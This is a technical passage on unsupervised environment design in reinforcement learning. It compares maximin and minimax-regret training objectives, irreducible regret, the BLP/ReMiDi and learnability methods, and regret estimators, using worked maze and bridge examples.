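Let b(θ) be the best return that any allowed policy earns on level θ, so that regret is

G(π;θ) = b(θ) − V(π;θ)

Suppose b(θ) has the same value, b, on every level. A policy then has its largest regret on the level where it has its lowest return, and

max over θ of G(π;θ) = b − [min over θ of V(π;θ)]

Minimising the left side maximises the lowest return, so the MMER and maximin policies are the same. A policy within ε of the optimum for one objective is also within ε of the optimum for the other. The argument works for both observed and hidden levels, provided both objectives choose from the same set of policies.

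Some tasks meet this condition exactly. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, there is no discounting, and every level has a policy that is certain to succeed. The expected return is then the probability of success, and the regret is the probability of failure. If a mouse may open one of three closed doors, and a piece of cheese worth 1 is behind one of them, the optimal policy under both objectives is to open each door with probability 1/3.

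If the cheese behind the third door is worth only 0.8, the two objectives choose different policies. The MMER mouse now opens the third door less often, with probability 3/13 compared with 5/13 for each of the others, because missing the cheese there causes less regret. The maximin mouse opens the third door more often. It needs the same expected return wherever the cheese is, so x₁ = x₂ = 0.8x₃, which gives probability 5/13 for the third door and 4/13 for each of the others.

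When the best return b(θ) varies little with θ, a policy that is optimal under one objective is close to optimal under the other. Suppose b(θ) ranges from b₁ to b₂. For any policy, the largest regret plus the lowest return lies between b₁ and b₂. A maximin policy therefore has a largest regret of at most M + (b₂ − b₁), where M is the smallest achievable maximum regret. The lowest return of an MMER policy is at most b₂ − b₁ below the highest that any policy can guarantee. In the three-door example, each policy is therefore within 0.2 of the optimum under the other objective. In the bridge example, the best returns differ by 0.9, so the bound rules out very little.

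The two objectives can agree even when the best possible return differs between levels. If one policy is optimal on every level, it satisfies both. They also agree in an example from Beukman and colleagues that combines T-shaped mazes, where the goal is hidden, with ordinary mazes. Both objectives require the policy to choose each arm of the T-mazes with equal probability, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1. No policy has a lower average return or higher regret in the ordinary mazes, so both objectives accept any behaviour there.

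### Adding a constant to one level

A fixed payment whenever the hidden bridge is down doesn't change the MMER policy, because the payment cancels out of the regret. It can change the maximin policy, as the payment of 0.5 did in the earlier example, and how much that policy changes depends on the size of the payment.

If the payment is c, an agent that crosses with probability p earns 0.2 + 0.8p on level A and c + 0.1(1 − p) on level B. When c is between 0.1 and 1, the lower of the two returns is highest when they are equal, at p = (c − 0.1)/0.9.

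| Payment on B | Best return on B | Maximin probability of crossing | MMER probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 8/9 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 4/9 | 8/9 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 1 | 8/9 |

The two policies are the same when the payment is 0.9, which makes the best return 1.0 on both levels. In general, minimax regret chooses the policy that maximin would choose if payments first raised every level to the same best return.

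Whether the constants added to the returns should affect the choice of policy depends on what the returns measure. If they measure battery charge, an agent with an extra 0.9 on level B is at less risk there, and a cautious agent can reasonably focus on level A. If the designer set the zero point of each level's score separately and arbitrarily, adding a constant only moves that zero point, and a policy that changes as a result depends on an arbitrary scoring choice.

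### When the policy observes the level

If the agent can see whether the bridge is up, one policy can be optimal on both levels, and the conflict becomes much milder. Let m be the lowest of the best returns:

m = min over θ of b(θ)

Here m is the smallest of the levels' best achievable returns. No policy can earn more than m on the level where the best return is m, so no policy's lowest return can exceed m. A policy that is optimal on every level has a lowest return of m, so a policy is maximin exactly when it earns at least m on every level.

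Every exact MMER policy passes this test because it is optimal on every level when levels are observed. An ε-approximate MMER policy is within ε of the best return on every level. Its lowest return is therefore at least m − ε, so it is also an ε-approximate maximin policy.

The converse is false. In the bridge example, m is 0.1. An agent that stays on both levels earns 0.2 on A and 0.1 on B, so its policy is maximin, even though it can see that the bridge is up on A and gives up 0.8 by not crossing. The maximin objective doesn't constrain behaviour on A at all, because even the worst policy earns 0.2 there, which is more than m.

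When the agent observes the level, every MMER policy is also a maximin policy, but so are many worse ones. A tie-breaking rule could fix this by rejecting any maximin policy when another policy does better on at least one level and no worse on the rest. A policy that falls short on one level can be improved there without changing its behaviour on the others, so only policies that are optimal on every level would survive. These are exactly the MMER policies. But ordinary training against a return-minimising adversary doesn't apply this rule. Once the adversary has settled on level B, the agent gets no reward for learning to cross on A.

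### When the level is hidden

If the agent can't see the bridge, raising its return on one level lowers its return on the other. The return on B is 0.1(1 − p), which is always below the return on A, so the lowest return depends only on B. That return is highest when the agent never crosses, so always staying is the only maximin policy. This policy and an adversary that always chooses B form an equilibrium of the return game.

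| Policy | Return on A | Return on B | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (always stay) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| MMER (cross with probability 8/9) | 0.911 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.089 |

Neither policy is better on both levels, so a tie-breaking rule can't choose between them. The maximin policy gains 0.089 on B but loses eight times as much, 0.711, on A. The MMER policy guarantees a return almost 90% lower than the highest the agent could have guaranteed.

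The two policies differ more when the reward for crossing is larger. If a successful crossing were worth 1,000 instead of 1, the maximin agent would still always stay, because its lowest return would still be the one on B. The MMER agent would stay only about one time in ten thousand, and its expected return on B would fall to about 0.00001. A designer who finds the maximin agent far too timid probably assumes that the return on B matters little, but the MMER agent would be reckless if that return were the last bit of charge a rover needed to survive.

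### What each adversary looks for

Suppose a mouse hasn't yet learned to find cheese. It earns 0 in both solvable and sealed mazes, so a return-minimising adversary has no reason to prefer either. Once the mouse starts to solve some mazes, the adversary does better by choosing sealed ones, and this incentive grows as the mouse improves. If training consists only of sealed mazes, every action leads to a return of 0. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing the returns that follow different actions, so it can't improve the policy when those returns are all the same. A small penalty for each step would make this worse, because the mouse would learn to stand still.

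A regret-maximising adversary gains nothing from a sealed maze, because even the best policy earns 0 there. Dennis and colleagues argue that the adversary also has a reason to start with easy mazes if faster solutions earn more. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mouse that fails everywhere has a regret of about 0.95 when the cheese is 5 steps away and about 0.61 when it is 50 steps away. The adversary therefore places the cheese nearby. Once the mouse can find it, the regret there disappears and the adversary must move to longer routes.

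This incentive works only if the adversary comes across solvable levels. Dennis and colleagues also tried a version of PAIRED in which the adversary chose what to put in each grid cell in turn. Its agents solved mazes with routes of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 when the adversary placed a limited number of objects anywhere in the grid. They suggest that this kind of adversary, before training, mostly builds impossible mazes. Both agents then fail, so the estimated regret is zero whatever the adversary does, and it can't learn to build better mazes.

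### A maximin policy that does as little as possible

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about how badly a maximin policy can perform when it observes the level. For each level θ, let c(θ) be the smallest return, at or above m, that some policy earns on that level. They describe c as a return floor. The theorem establishes that some maximin policy has an average return in deployment of

V(π;Λ) = Σ Λ(θ) c(θ)

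where Λ is the deployment distribution. The proof constructs the policy as follows:

- Start with a policy that is optimal on every level, and find the levels where even this policy earns the least. A return-minimising adversary would choose only these levels, and the best return on them is m.
- On these levels, the new policy does the same as the optimal one and earns m.
- On every other level, the new policy earns only c(θ).

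The new policy earns at least m on every level, and no policy can guarantee more than m, so it is a maximin policy. Averaging its returns over the deployment levels gives the formula.

On most levels, c(θ) equals m, because a policy can get any return between the worst and the best on a level by mixing good and bad behaviour in the right proportion. The exception is a level where even the worst policy earns more than m. Level A at the bridge is one of these, so c(A) is 0.2, while c(B) is 0.1. The construction then produces the agent that watches the bridge and stays whatever it sees. If the set of mazes includes a sealed one, m is 0, and the construction permits a mouse that never touches the cheese in any maze.

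The theorem concerns an exact maximin policy against a perfect adversary, so it needs no approximation, unlike the corresponding result for maximum expected value (MEV). Both results show only that at least one acceptable policy is bad.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues present the theorem as showing that maximin is susceptible to goal misgeneralization, but the formula involves only the return for the true goal, not a proxy. The link is clear when some maze is sealed and no return is negative, because every policy is then maximin, including one that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese. If every maze is solvable, m is above 0, and a mouse that never collects cheese outside the corner is not maximin. A mouse that visits the corner first and then goes to the cheese might still be maximin if the detour is short enough. The possible damage therefore depends on how low m is.

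### Experiments with return-minimising adversaries

Dennis and colleagues made an early comparison when they introduced PAIRED in 2020. They removed the second agent and rewarded the level-building program for lowering the remaining agent's return, but kept the same design for the networks and searched over the same settings. Agents trained this way solved mazes no longer than those solved by agents trained on random levels. Training whole populations of agents and adversaries didn't help. The difference was largest on two difficult mazes that a person had designed and that no agent had met in training. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten attempts each:

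| Training method | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimising adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random levels | 0% | 0% |

In an experiment with a simulated hopping robot, Dennis and colleagues first limited the extra torques that the return-minimising adversary could apply to the joints, raising the limit from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the adversary could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. Under PAIRED, the task remained solvable. The robots trained with PAIRED also performed better when the mass and friction were changed. The early part of the run suggests that a return-minimising adversary can be useful while a limit stops it from making the task impossible, but the designer has to know where to set that limit.

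Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2025, because they could change the objective without changing the rest of the method. They used robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥), in which the adversary keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. They also used two versions of ACCEL, which adds edited copies of stored levels. To turn these regret-maximising adversaries into return-minimising ones, they replaced the regret estimate for each level with

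−V̂(π;θ)

where V̂ is the average return in the agent's most recent attempts at the level. The adversary then keeps the levels with the lowest returns.

The experiments used two environments. In "Cheese in the Corner", a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner during training. In "Keys and Chests", the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens and needs a key for each, and the proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. Agents trained against an adversary that minimises return did badly on levels where the true goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour, and also on ordinary levels, where the two goals agree. These agents lacked the basic skill that lets an agent trained on random levels do well on ordinary levels, even if it has learned the wrong goal.

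The adversaries' stores quickly filled with levels where the estimated return was zero. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of stored levels for most training distributions. Only about 18% of generated levels are unsolvable when the cheese is in the corner, and about 7% when it can be anywhere in the maze. A corner has only two neighbouring cells, and each contains a wall with probability 0.25, so those two cells alone cut it off in about one in 16 mazes.

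As the proportion of levels with randomly placed cheese (α) rises, the share of unsolvable levels in the store falls to around 50%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give this figure for α = 0, but they presumably mean α = 1, because they are describing what happens as α increases and they attribute the fall to the lower baseline of 7%. If so, the adversary had more trouble finding unsolvable levels in absolute terms, but it still raised their share about sevenfold, compared with a rise from 18% to 80% at the other end of the range.

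Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the failure comes mainly from levels where the agent never receives any reward, whether or not a better agent could. A solvable maze that the mouse has never solved gives it no more to learn from than a sealed one. This is a problem with training, while the theorem is about what the objective permits, and the experiment can't separate the two. In an environment with sealed mazes and no negative returns, every policy is an exact maximin policy, including those of the failed agents.

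The tests in both papers also measure success on levels where success is possible, or usually possible. If every policy has a lowest return of zero, testing the lowest return couldn't distinguish a good agent from a useless one, though a supporter of maximin could still object that maximin isn't meant to maximise success on these levels.

### Leaving out the unsolvable levels

The obvious fix is to forbid the adversary from using unsolvable levels. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) proposes one such method, FARR. The designer sets a benchmark reward, and a level counts as feasible if an agent could reach that benchmark there with enough training. The adversary then looks for feasible levels where the current agent earns the least. Lanier and colleagues report that, in a grid world and three simulated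 control tasks, agents trained with FARR performed better on feasible levels chosen by an adversary than agents trained with an ordinary return-minimising adversary, on random levels, or with a regret objective. This test closely matches what FARR optimises, so the results are better evidence against unrestricted maximin than against regret.

Limiting the adversary to solvable mazes helps more when the best returns in those mazes are close together. It would help a lot in Cheese in the Corner, where the discount factor is 0.999 and no shortest route is longer than 128 steps, so the best return in any solvable maze is at least 0.999¹²⁷, or about 0.88. A maximin mouse would then have to earn at least 0.88 on average in each solvable maze, so it could still detour through the corner but couldn't ignore the cheese. Sealed mazes therefore cause nearly all of the maximin objective's problems in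 this environment, although a return-minimising adversary might still fill training with solvable mazes that the mouse never solves.

With heavier discounting, a maximin policy can fall further short of the best return in easy mazes. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the longest route among the solvable mazes takes 100 steps, so m is about 0.37. In a maze where the cheese is 5 steps away, the best return is about 0.95. A maximin mouse could wander about and arrive after 100 steps. It could also go straight to the cheese 39% of the time and fail completely the other 61%, because its expected return would still be above m. Either way, its regret would be about 0.58.

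Keys and Chests has a similar problem even with light discounting. The mouse can open up to three chests, but walls may cut some of them off. If one solvable maze has a single reachable chest, m is below 1, while the best return in other mazes is close to 3. In many of those mazes, a maximin mouse could open one chest promptly and then collect keys for the rest of its time. Removing every unsolvable maze therefore doesn't rule out pursuit of the proxy goal, collecting keys.

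At the hidden bridge, both levels have a best return above 0, so excluding levels where nothing can be earned does not change the maximin agent's choice. With a benchmark of 0.1 or less, both levels are feasible and the agent always stays. With a benchmark above 0.1 and up to 1.0, only level A is feasible, so the agent always crosses and earns nothing when the bridge is down. No benchmark makes the agent cross with probability 8/9.

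A designer could instead compare the return on each level with the best return possible there and minimise the largest shortfall, which is the regret objective. This requires an estimate of the best return on every level, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. FARR already loses part of this advantage, because checking whether a level is feasible requires some information about what a well-trained agent could earn there.

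## Regret that no policy can remove when the level is hidden

Regret compares an agent with the best policy for its level, but an agent that can't tell which level it is in may be unable to match that policy. At the hidden bridge, crossing is best on level A and staying is best on level B, so any policy falls short on at least one of them. A regret-maximising adversary may keep choosing levels like these even when the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

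### Splitting regret into two parts

The irreducible regret of a level distribution Λ is the lowest average regret that any allowed policy can have under it:

I(Λ) = min over π of G(π;Λ)

If level A has probability a, the expected regret at the bridge is 0.1(1 − a) for crossing and 0.8a for staying. The regret that no policy can remove is the smaller of the two, which is 0.05 when the levels are equally likely and 0 when one level is certain.

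*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that, for any choice between two actions, irreducible regret is positive exactly when each action has some chance of being strictly better than the other. When a = 1/9, crossing and staying earn the same on average, but irreducible regret is at its highest, 4/45, because the agent would still gain by finding out which level it was in. Decision theorists call this gain the expected value of perfect information.

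Abdel Sadek and colleagues use irreducible regret to split a policy's average regret into two parts. Let b(θ) again be the best return that any allowed policy earns on level θ. Then

G(π;Λ) = Σ Λ(θ) b(θ) − V(π;Λ)

The sum doesn't depend on the policy, so

I(Λ) = Σ Λ(θ) b(θ) − [max over π′ of V(π′;Λ)]

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

G(π;Λ) = { [max over π′ of V(π′;Λ)] − V(π;Λ) } + I(Λ)

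The part in braces is the avoidable shortfall, the gap in expected return between the policy and the best available policy for the mixture. If the two bridge levels are equally likely and the agent always stays, its expected return is 0.15. Always crossing would give 0.5, so the avoidable shortfall is 0.35. Adding the irreducible regret of 0.05 gives 0.4, which is also the average of the agent's regrets on the two levels, 0.8 and 0.

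Training on Λ can reduce only the avoidable shortfall, but the adversary's payoff also includes the irreducible regret. The adversary may therefore choose a distribution with large irreducible regret even if the avoidable shortfall on it is already zero.

### The T-maze example

Beukman and colleagues use the two T-shaped mazes described earlier to show how much harm hiding the level can do. The agent gets a reward of 1 in the arm with the hidden goal and −1 in the other. If it goes left with probability p, its regret is 2(1 − p) when the goal is on the left and 2p when it is on the right. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when p is one half, where both equal 1.

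Reaching the goal in an ordinary maze gives a reward of 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9, and the T-mazes determine the smallest achievable maximum regret, M, which is 1.0. Any policy that picks an arm by coin toss in the T-mazes is therefore an exact minimax expected regret (MMER) policy, even if it fails every ordinary maze. The agent can tell the two kinds of maze apart by looking, so it could learn to solve the ordinary mazes without doing any worse in the T-mazes.

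At equilibrium, the adversary plays each T-maze half the time and never shows the agent an ordinary maze. The agent can't improve on the T-mazes, so it stops learning even though it could still get better at ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Chance and the network's starting parameters then determine how well the agent handles ordinary mazes.

When the adversary's objective is based on regret instead of return, it no longer gains by choosing impossible levels, but it can still gain by choosing levels where the agent has to guess. In a T-maze, for example, regret is measured against a policy that always turns the correct way for that maze, and the agent can't know which way that is.

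### What remains of the guarantee

When the policy observes the level, an ε-approximate MMER policy comes within ε of the best average return under every level distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version for hidden levels:

V(π;Λ) ≥ [max over π′ of V(π′;Λ)] − ε − g(Λ), where g(Λ) = M − I(Λ)

The extra term g(Λ) is the irreducible regret gap. The result follows from the decomposition, because the policy's average regret under Λ is at most M + ε and I(Λ) of that is irreducible. The avoidable shortfall is therefore at most M + ε − I(Λ).

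The gap is small if deployment is about as hard to guess as the adversary's worst case, and large if deployment is easier. For an exact MMER policy in the T-maze example, and assuming that one policy can solve all the ordinary mazes, the theorem gives:

| Levels in deployment | Best average return | Irreducible regret | Gap | Guaranteed average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both T-mazes, equally likely | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
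| Only the T-maze with the goal on the left | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Only ordinary mazes | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

In the last row, the theorem's lower bound on return is −0.1 in mazes where even a useless agent earns 0, so the bound guarantees nothing. The protection against goal misgeneralization disappears too. If the goal in the ordinary mazes is a piece of cheese worth 0.9, ignoring the cheese and running to the corner is still an exact MMER policy, because of two T-mazes that the mouse may never meet in deployment.

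The same formula describes a different kind of loss at the bridge. If the bridge is up 1% of the time, the irreducible regret is 0.008 and the gap is about 0.081, which is how much less the MMER policy earns than an agent that always stays. The agent can't recover this loss without increasing its regret on level A, because the two levels look the same. In the ordinary mazes, it could recover the whole loss without increasing its regret on other levels, and a better objective should make it do so.

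### Solving the game again on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues propose an objective called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP), which involves solving a series of regret games. It relies on trajectories, which are the sequences of observations and actions up to some point in an episode.

- Find an equilibrium of the ordinary regret game.
- Collect the levels that the adversary plays, and fix the agent's behaviour on every trajectory that can occur when it follows its policy on those levels.
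- Find an equilibrium of a new regret game in which the adversary chooses only from the remaining levels and the agent can change its behaviour only on other trajectories.
- Repeat until an adversary has played every level.

In the T-maze example, the first game settles what the agent does in T-mazes, which is to toss a coin. The second adversary can choose only ordinary mazes. These look different from T-mazes from the start, so the agent can change its behaviour in them, and it has to solve them to reach equilibrium. The final policy tosses a coin in T-mazes and solves all the other mazes.

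According to the refinement theorem, the new policy in each round is still an MMER policy for the full set of levels. Its regret is unchanged on every level that an earlier adversary played, and its largest regret on all other levels is no higher than before.

The proof considers two groups of levels. On the levels already played, the agent behaves as before, so its returns can't change. On the others, it could have kept its old policy, so its worst regret in the new equilibrium can't be higher than it was under that policy. The largest regret overall therefore can't rise above M. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any round will produce a strict improvement.

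A second theorem explains the word "Bayesian". At every point the final policy can reach, it acts as if it had assigned a probability to each level, updated those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chosen the best action under the updated probabilities. The starting probabilities come from the first adversary whose levels can lead to that point.

Applying minimax regret afresh at each point, given what the agent has seen so far, would be a simpler repair, but Beukman and colleagues show why it fails. Suppose an agent must bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after seeing a signal that is correct 99% of the time. Betting on the signal earns $98 on average in both levels, while the comparator earns $100, so the regret is only $2. After the signal appears, however, both levels are still possible, and a fresh minimax regret calculation leaves out how likely each one is. The resulting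 policy is to toss a coin, which has a regret of $100. BLP avoids this by never changing behaviour that an earlier game has fixed.

The disadvantage is that the result can depend on which equilibrium the first game reaches. Suppose a third T-maze looks exactly like the other two, but both of its arms give a reward of 0.5 if the agent whistles at the junction and 0 if it doesn't. Whistling changes nothing in the other mazes. An agent that tosses a coin and never whistles has a regret of 0.5 in the third maze, less than the 1.0 it has in the first two, so the first game can end with this agent. It can't learn to whistle in later rounds, because its behaviour at the junction is already fixed. Beukman and colleagues suggest a stricter objective for future work, leximinimax regret, which would favour the whistling policy because it would break ties by comparing the second-highest regret, then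 the third, and so on.

### ReMiDi and its experiments

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is an algorithm for finding BLP policies. In its ideal form, each round trains a new policy and a new adversary until they reach equilibrium, then combines the new policy with the earlier ones. The combined policy follows the earlier behaviour on settled trajectories and the new behaviour elsewhere. In the worst case, the algorithm needs as many rounds as there are levels.

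ReMiDi, the practical version, builds on PLR⊥ and its store of high-regret levels. After a fixed number of training steps, it starts a new store. It rejects any level on which the agent's whole trajectory also occurs on a level in an earlier store. It trains one network throughout, updating it only on the parts of a trajectory that differ from those earlier levels. In the maze experiments, it used four stores.

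ReMiDi replays the agent's actions on the stored levels to check whether a trajectory could have occurred earlier, which works because the test environments are deterministic. For environments with chance events, Beukman and colleagues suggest either treating the random seed as part of the level or training a model to estimate how likely each trajectory is. Including the seed in the level would also change the regret, because the agent would then be compared with the best policy for one particular sequence of chance events.

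The 2024 experiments compared ReMiDi with ordinary PLR⊥, mostly using exact rather than estimated regret. In the smallest test, an agent chose between two actions on each of six levels, grouped into three pairs. The two levels in each pair looked the same to the agent. One pair worked like the T-mazes, with an irreducible regret of 1.0 when its levels were equally likely. In each of the other two pairs, the right action gave a return of 0.1 on one level and 0.7 on the other, and the wrong action gave −0.1 and −0.7. The action that was right on one level was wrong on the other. The method used for the bridge gives a lowest achievable maximum regret of 0.175 for each of these pairs. The ordinary regret-maximising adversary soon chose only the first pair, and the agent never reached the best achievable regret on the others. ReMiDi reached it on all three. When all six levels looked different,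 training with the ordinary adversary reduced regret to zero on every level.

In the maze experiments, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on these and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi went on to train on other levels and solved more of the test mazes. In a second version, half of the levels blanked out everything the agent could see. PLR⊥ then trained almost entirely on these blind levels, yet its agents solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's. Training on levels with high irreducible regret can therefore still help, since some of what the agent learns may carry over to other levels.

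Another test offered 64 levers, only one of them correct. When the agent could see which one it was, the reward was 1 for a correct pull and −1 for a wrong one; when it couldn't, the rewards were 10 and −10. Guessing at random when the answer is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while always pulling a wrong lever when the answer is visible has a regret of only 2. Agents trained with either PLR⊥ or ReMiDi found the hidden answer about one time in 64, which is the best that guessing can achieve. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agents were always right, but PLR⊥'s agents failed.

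The last test used four simulated robots. On some levels, they had to walk while a disturbance altered their movements. On others, they had to guess a hidden action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives the average return for walking without disturbances, over ten training runs:

| Training method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLR⊥ | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
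| Return-minimising adversary | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

These experiments show that regret stagnation can happen and that ReMiDi can relieve it, but not how common stagnation is. Beukman and colleagues designed the environments to have high irreducible regret, and they note that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those benchmarks, one policy can do well on every level, while in others, inaccurate regret estimates may have kept the adversary from settling on the levels with the highest true regret. If so, stagnation could become more serious as the estimates improve.

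### Choosing levels by what the agent can still learn

A different response is to stop choosing levels by regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, argue that an agent should train on levels it solves sometimes but not always. If it succeeds on a level with probability p, they define the level's learnability as

p(1 − p)

Learnability, p(1 − p), is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for those it solves half the time. The factor p is the agent's chance of a success it can learn from, and 1 − p is how much its success rate can still improve. Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier shown that, in two simple settings, choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each training step.

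Their method, Sampling For Learnability, typically tries the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Half of each training batch comes from these levels and half from new random ones. To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on those where it had done worst. In three sets of environments, their agents did better on these levels than agents trained with the existing methods they compared. Their agents also did better in a fourth set, where several robots navigate at once, but that test used hand-designed maps and 100 random ones. But in a single-robot navigation task, a version that used a measure close to true regret, and only solvable levels, did about as well. The advantage in that task probably came from avoiding poor estimates of regret, which the next section returns to, so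 it isn't evidence that regret is the wrong objective.

Learnability doesn't solve the T-maze problem either. An agent that guesses succeeds half the time in each T-maze, so these mazes get the highest possible score, while an ordinary maze that the agent never solves gets 0. A success rate of one half gets the same score whether the agent is still learning or has to guess. The random half of each batch would still include ordinary mazes, so training might not stall completely.

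Scoring levels by learnability also loses the guarantee that regret gives at equilibrium. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the result that, in the regret game, an agent at equilibrium can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet certain conditions. Suppose the adversary maximises learnability, and a mouse always finds the cheese unless it is in a dead end, where the mouse always fails. Every maze then has a score of 0. If the adversary plays only mazes that the mouse already solves as well as possible, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Yet in some mazes with the cheese in a dead end, the mouse's regret may be almost the full value of the cheese. A regret-maximising adversary would switch to those mazes.

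The equilibrium proof fails because lowering the adversary's score is not the same as raising the agent's return, so the game is no longer zero-sum. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that its training algorithm converges when the score is regret or negative return, but leaves the theory of learnability to future work. Even for regret, the proof only shows convergence to a point where neither player gains from a small change, which may not be a true equilibrium.

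Monette and colleagues also extend learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes by using the variance of the agent's returns on a level. This measure favours the T-mazes even more, because a coin toss between 1 and −1 has a variance of 1, while the variance in an ordinary maze, where the return is 0.9 or 0, is at most about 0.20.

Another part of their method does more to prevent stagnation. They reward the adversary for spreading its choices over many levels, with a coefficient α setting the strength of the reward. The adversary's best response is then to choose each level with probability proportional to exp(regret/α). If α is 0.1, an ordinary maze that the agent always fails is about 37% as likely as a T-maze with a regret of 1.0, so the agent would keep seeing it. If α is 0.01, the ordinary maze is only about 0.005% as likely. A larger α prevents stagnation more reliably but weakens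 the guarantee, because the agent then minimises a softened version of its largest regret. Beukman and colleagues had already noted that a reward of this kind could help without removing the underlying problem.

More recently, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also used learnability to select training levels, citing its performance against common estimates of regret. *DiscoGen* (2026) summarises the trade-off fairly, describing regret as "theoretically principled" and learnability as "more empirically motivated".

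If someone can identify the level before the agent acts, a more direct way to remove irreducible regret is to prepare several policies and use the best one for that level. Lutz and colleagues consider a rescue team that can prepare only a few plans in advance but learns which routes are blocked before it sets out. Their algorithm finds the set of k policies with the smallest maximum regret when the best policy in the set is used on each level. Across their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to close to zero. In the bridge example, one policy that always crosses and one that always stays are enough to remove regret entirely, provided that someone checks the bridge first.

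## Whether training finds a minimax expected regret policy

The equilibrium proof assumes that the adversary knows every policy's regret and that both players have already settled on best responses. In practice, nobody knows the best possible return on most levels, so the adversary has to estimate regret. The agent and the adversary also learn at the same time, in small steps, and may never settle on best responses. In experiments on small mazes, training worked well when the estimates were exact and the adversary could produce more of the levels that mattered. With a cruder estimate, it sometimes did worse than training on random levels.

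### Estimating regret without the comparator

Regret is b(θ) − V(π;θ), where b(θ) is the best return on the level. Averaging the returns from a few runs of the policy gives a fair estimate of V(π;θ), but b(θ) is hard to estimate, and the main estimators differ in what they use in its place.

An exact solver calculates b(θ) from the rules of the environment. For a maze with one piece of cheese, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a shortest-path algorithm. If the shortest route takes d steps, the best return is γ^(d−1). In Keys and Chests, where the order of collection matters, their solver compares 21,600 possible orders for each level. This is feasible because the mazes are small and the rules are simple.

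PAIRED replaces b(θ) with a second agent's average return. Apart from noise in the averages, the resulting estimate can't exceed the true regret, but it can be far too low.

A cheaper method is to keep a record of the highest return that any attempt at the level has ever earned:

Ĝ(π;θ) = R_max(θ) − V̂(π;θ)

Here R_max(θ) is that record and V̂(π;θ) is the policy's average return in its latest attempts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this the max-latest estimator. It is similar to maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), which *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced. MaxMC replaces the average return with the predictions of a value network, a part of the agent that learns to predict future return from its current observations.

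Positive value loss, another common estimator, doesn't try to estimate b(θ) at all. It measures how far the agent's results exceed the value network's predictions:

PVL = (1/T) Σ max( Σ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 ), where δₖ = rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ)

The outer sum runs over the T steps t of an episode, and the inner sum runs from step t to the end. V(oₖ) is the predicted return from observation oₖ, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later steps get. When λ is 1, the inner sum is the return the agent earned from step t on, minus the return the network predicted at that step. The formula counts a negative difference as 0. The idea is that an agent that earns more than predicted probably has more to learn on that level.

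### Two levels that mislead the estimators

Suppose every action on a level gives a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Every policy then has an expected return of 0.5, so the regret is 0. But after a few attempts, the highest return seen is 1 and the current average is about 0.5, so the max-latest estimate of regret is about 0.5. More training can't lower this estimate, because every policy is already optimal. An adversary that relies on it will keep choosing the level.

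If a maze is solvable but no attempt has solved it, the highest return seen and the current average are both 0. The estimated regret is therefore 0, although the true regret may be close to 1. The estimate is also 0 for a maze where walls seal off the cheese, so it cannot distinguish the two.

| Estimator | Every action pays 1 or 0 (true regret 0) | Solvable but never solved (true regret near 1) |
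|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 0 | near 1 |
| Second agent | 0 | 0, if the second agent also fails |
| Highest return seen | 0.5 | 0 |
| Positive value loss | 0.25 | 0 |

The figures for positive value loss assume that the network's predictions are accurate. On the random level, the network predicts 0.5, so the agent beats the prediction by 0.5 half the time. The rest of the time it falls short, which counts as 0.

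Overestimating regret on a level with random outcomes wastes training time. Underestimating it on an unsolved level is worse, because a regret-maximising adversary is supposed to find those failures. If nothing on a level happens by chance, as in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the highest return seen can't exceed b(θ), so the regret estimate can be too low but not too high. The highest return seen can still be useful there. If a mouse once stumbled on the cheese and has since learned to ignore it, the highest return still includes that success, so the regret estimate is high.

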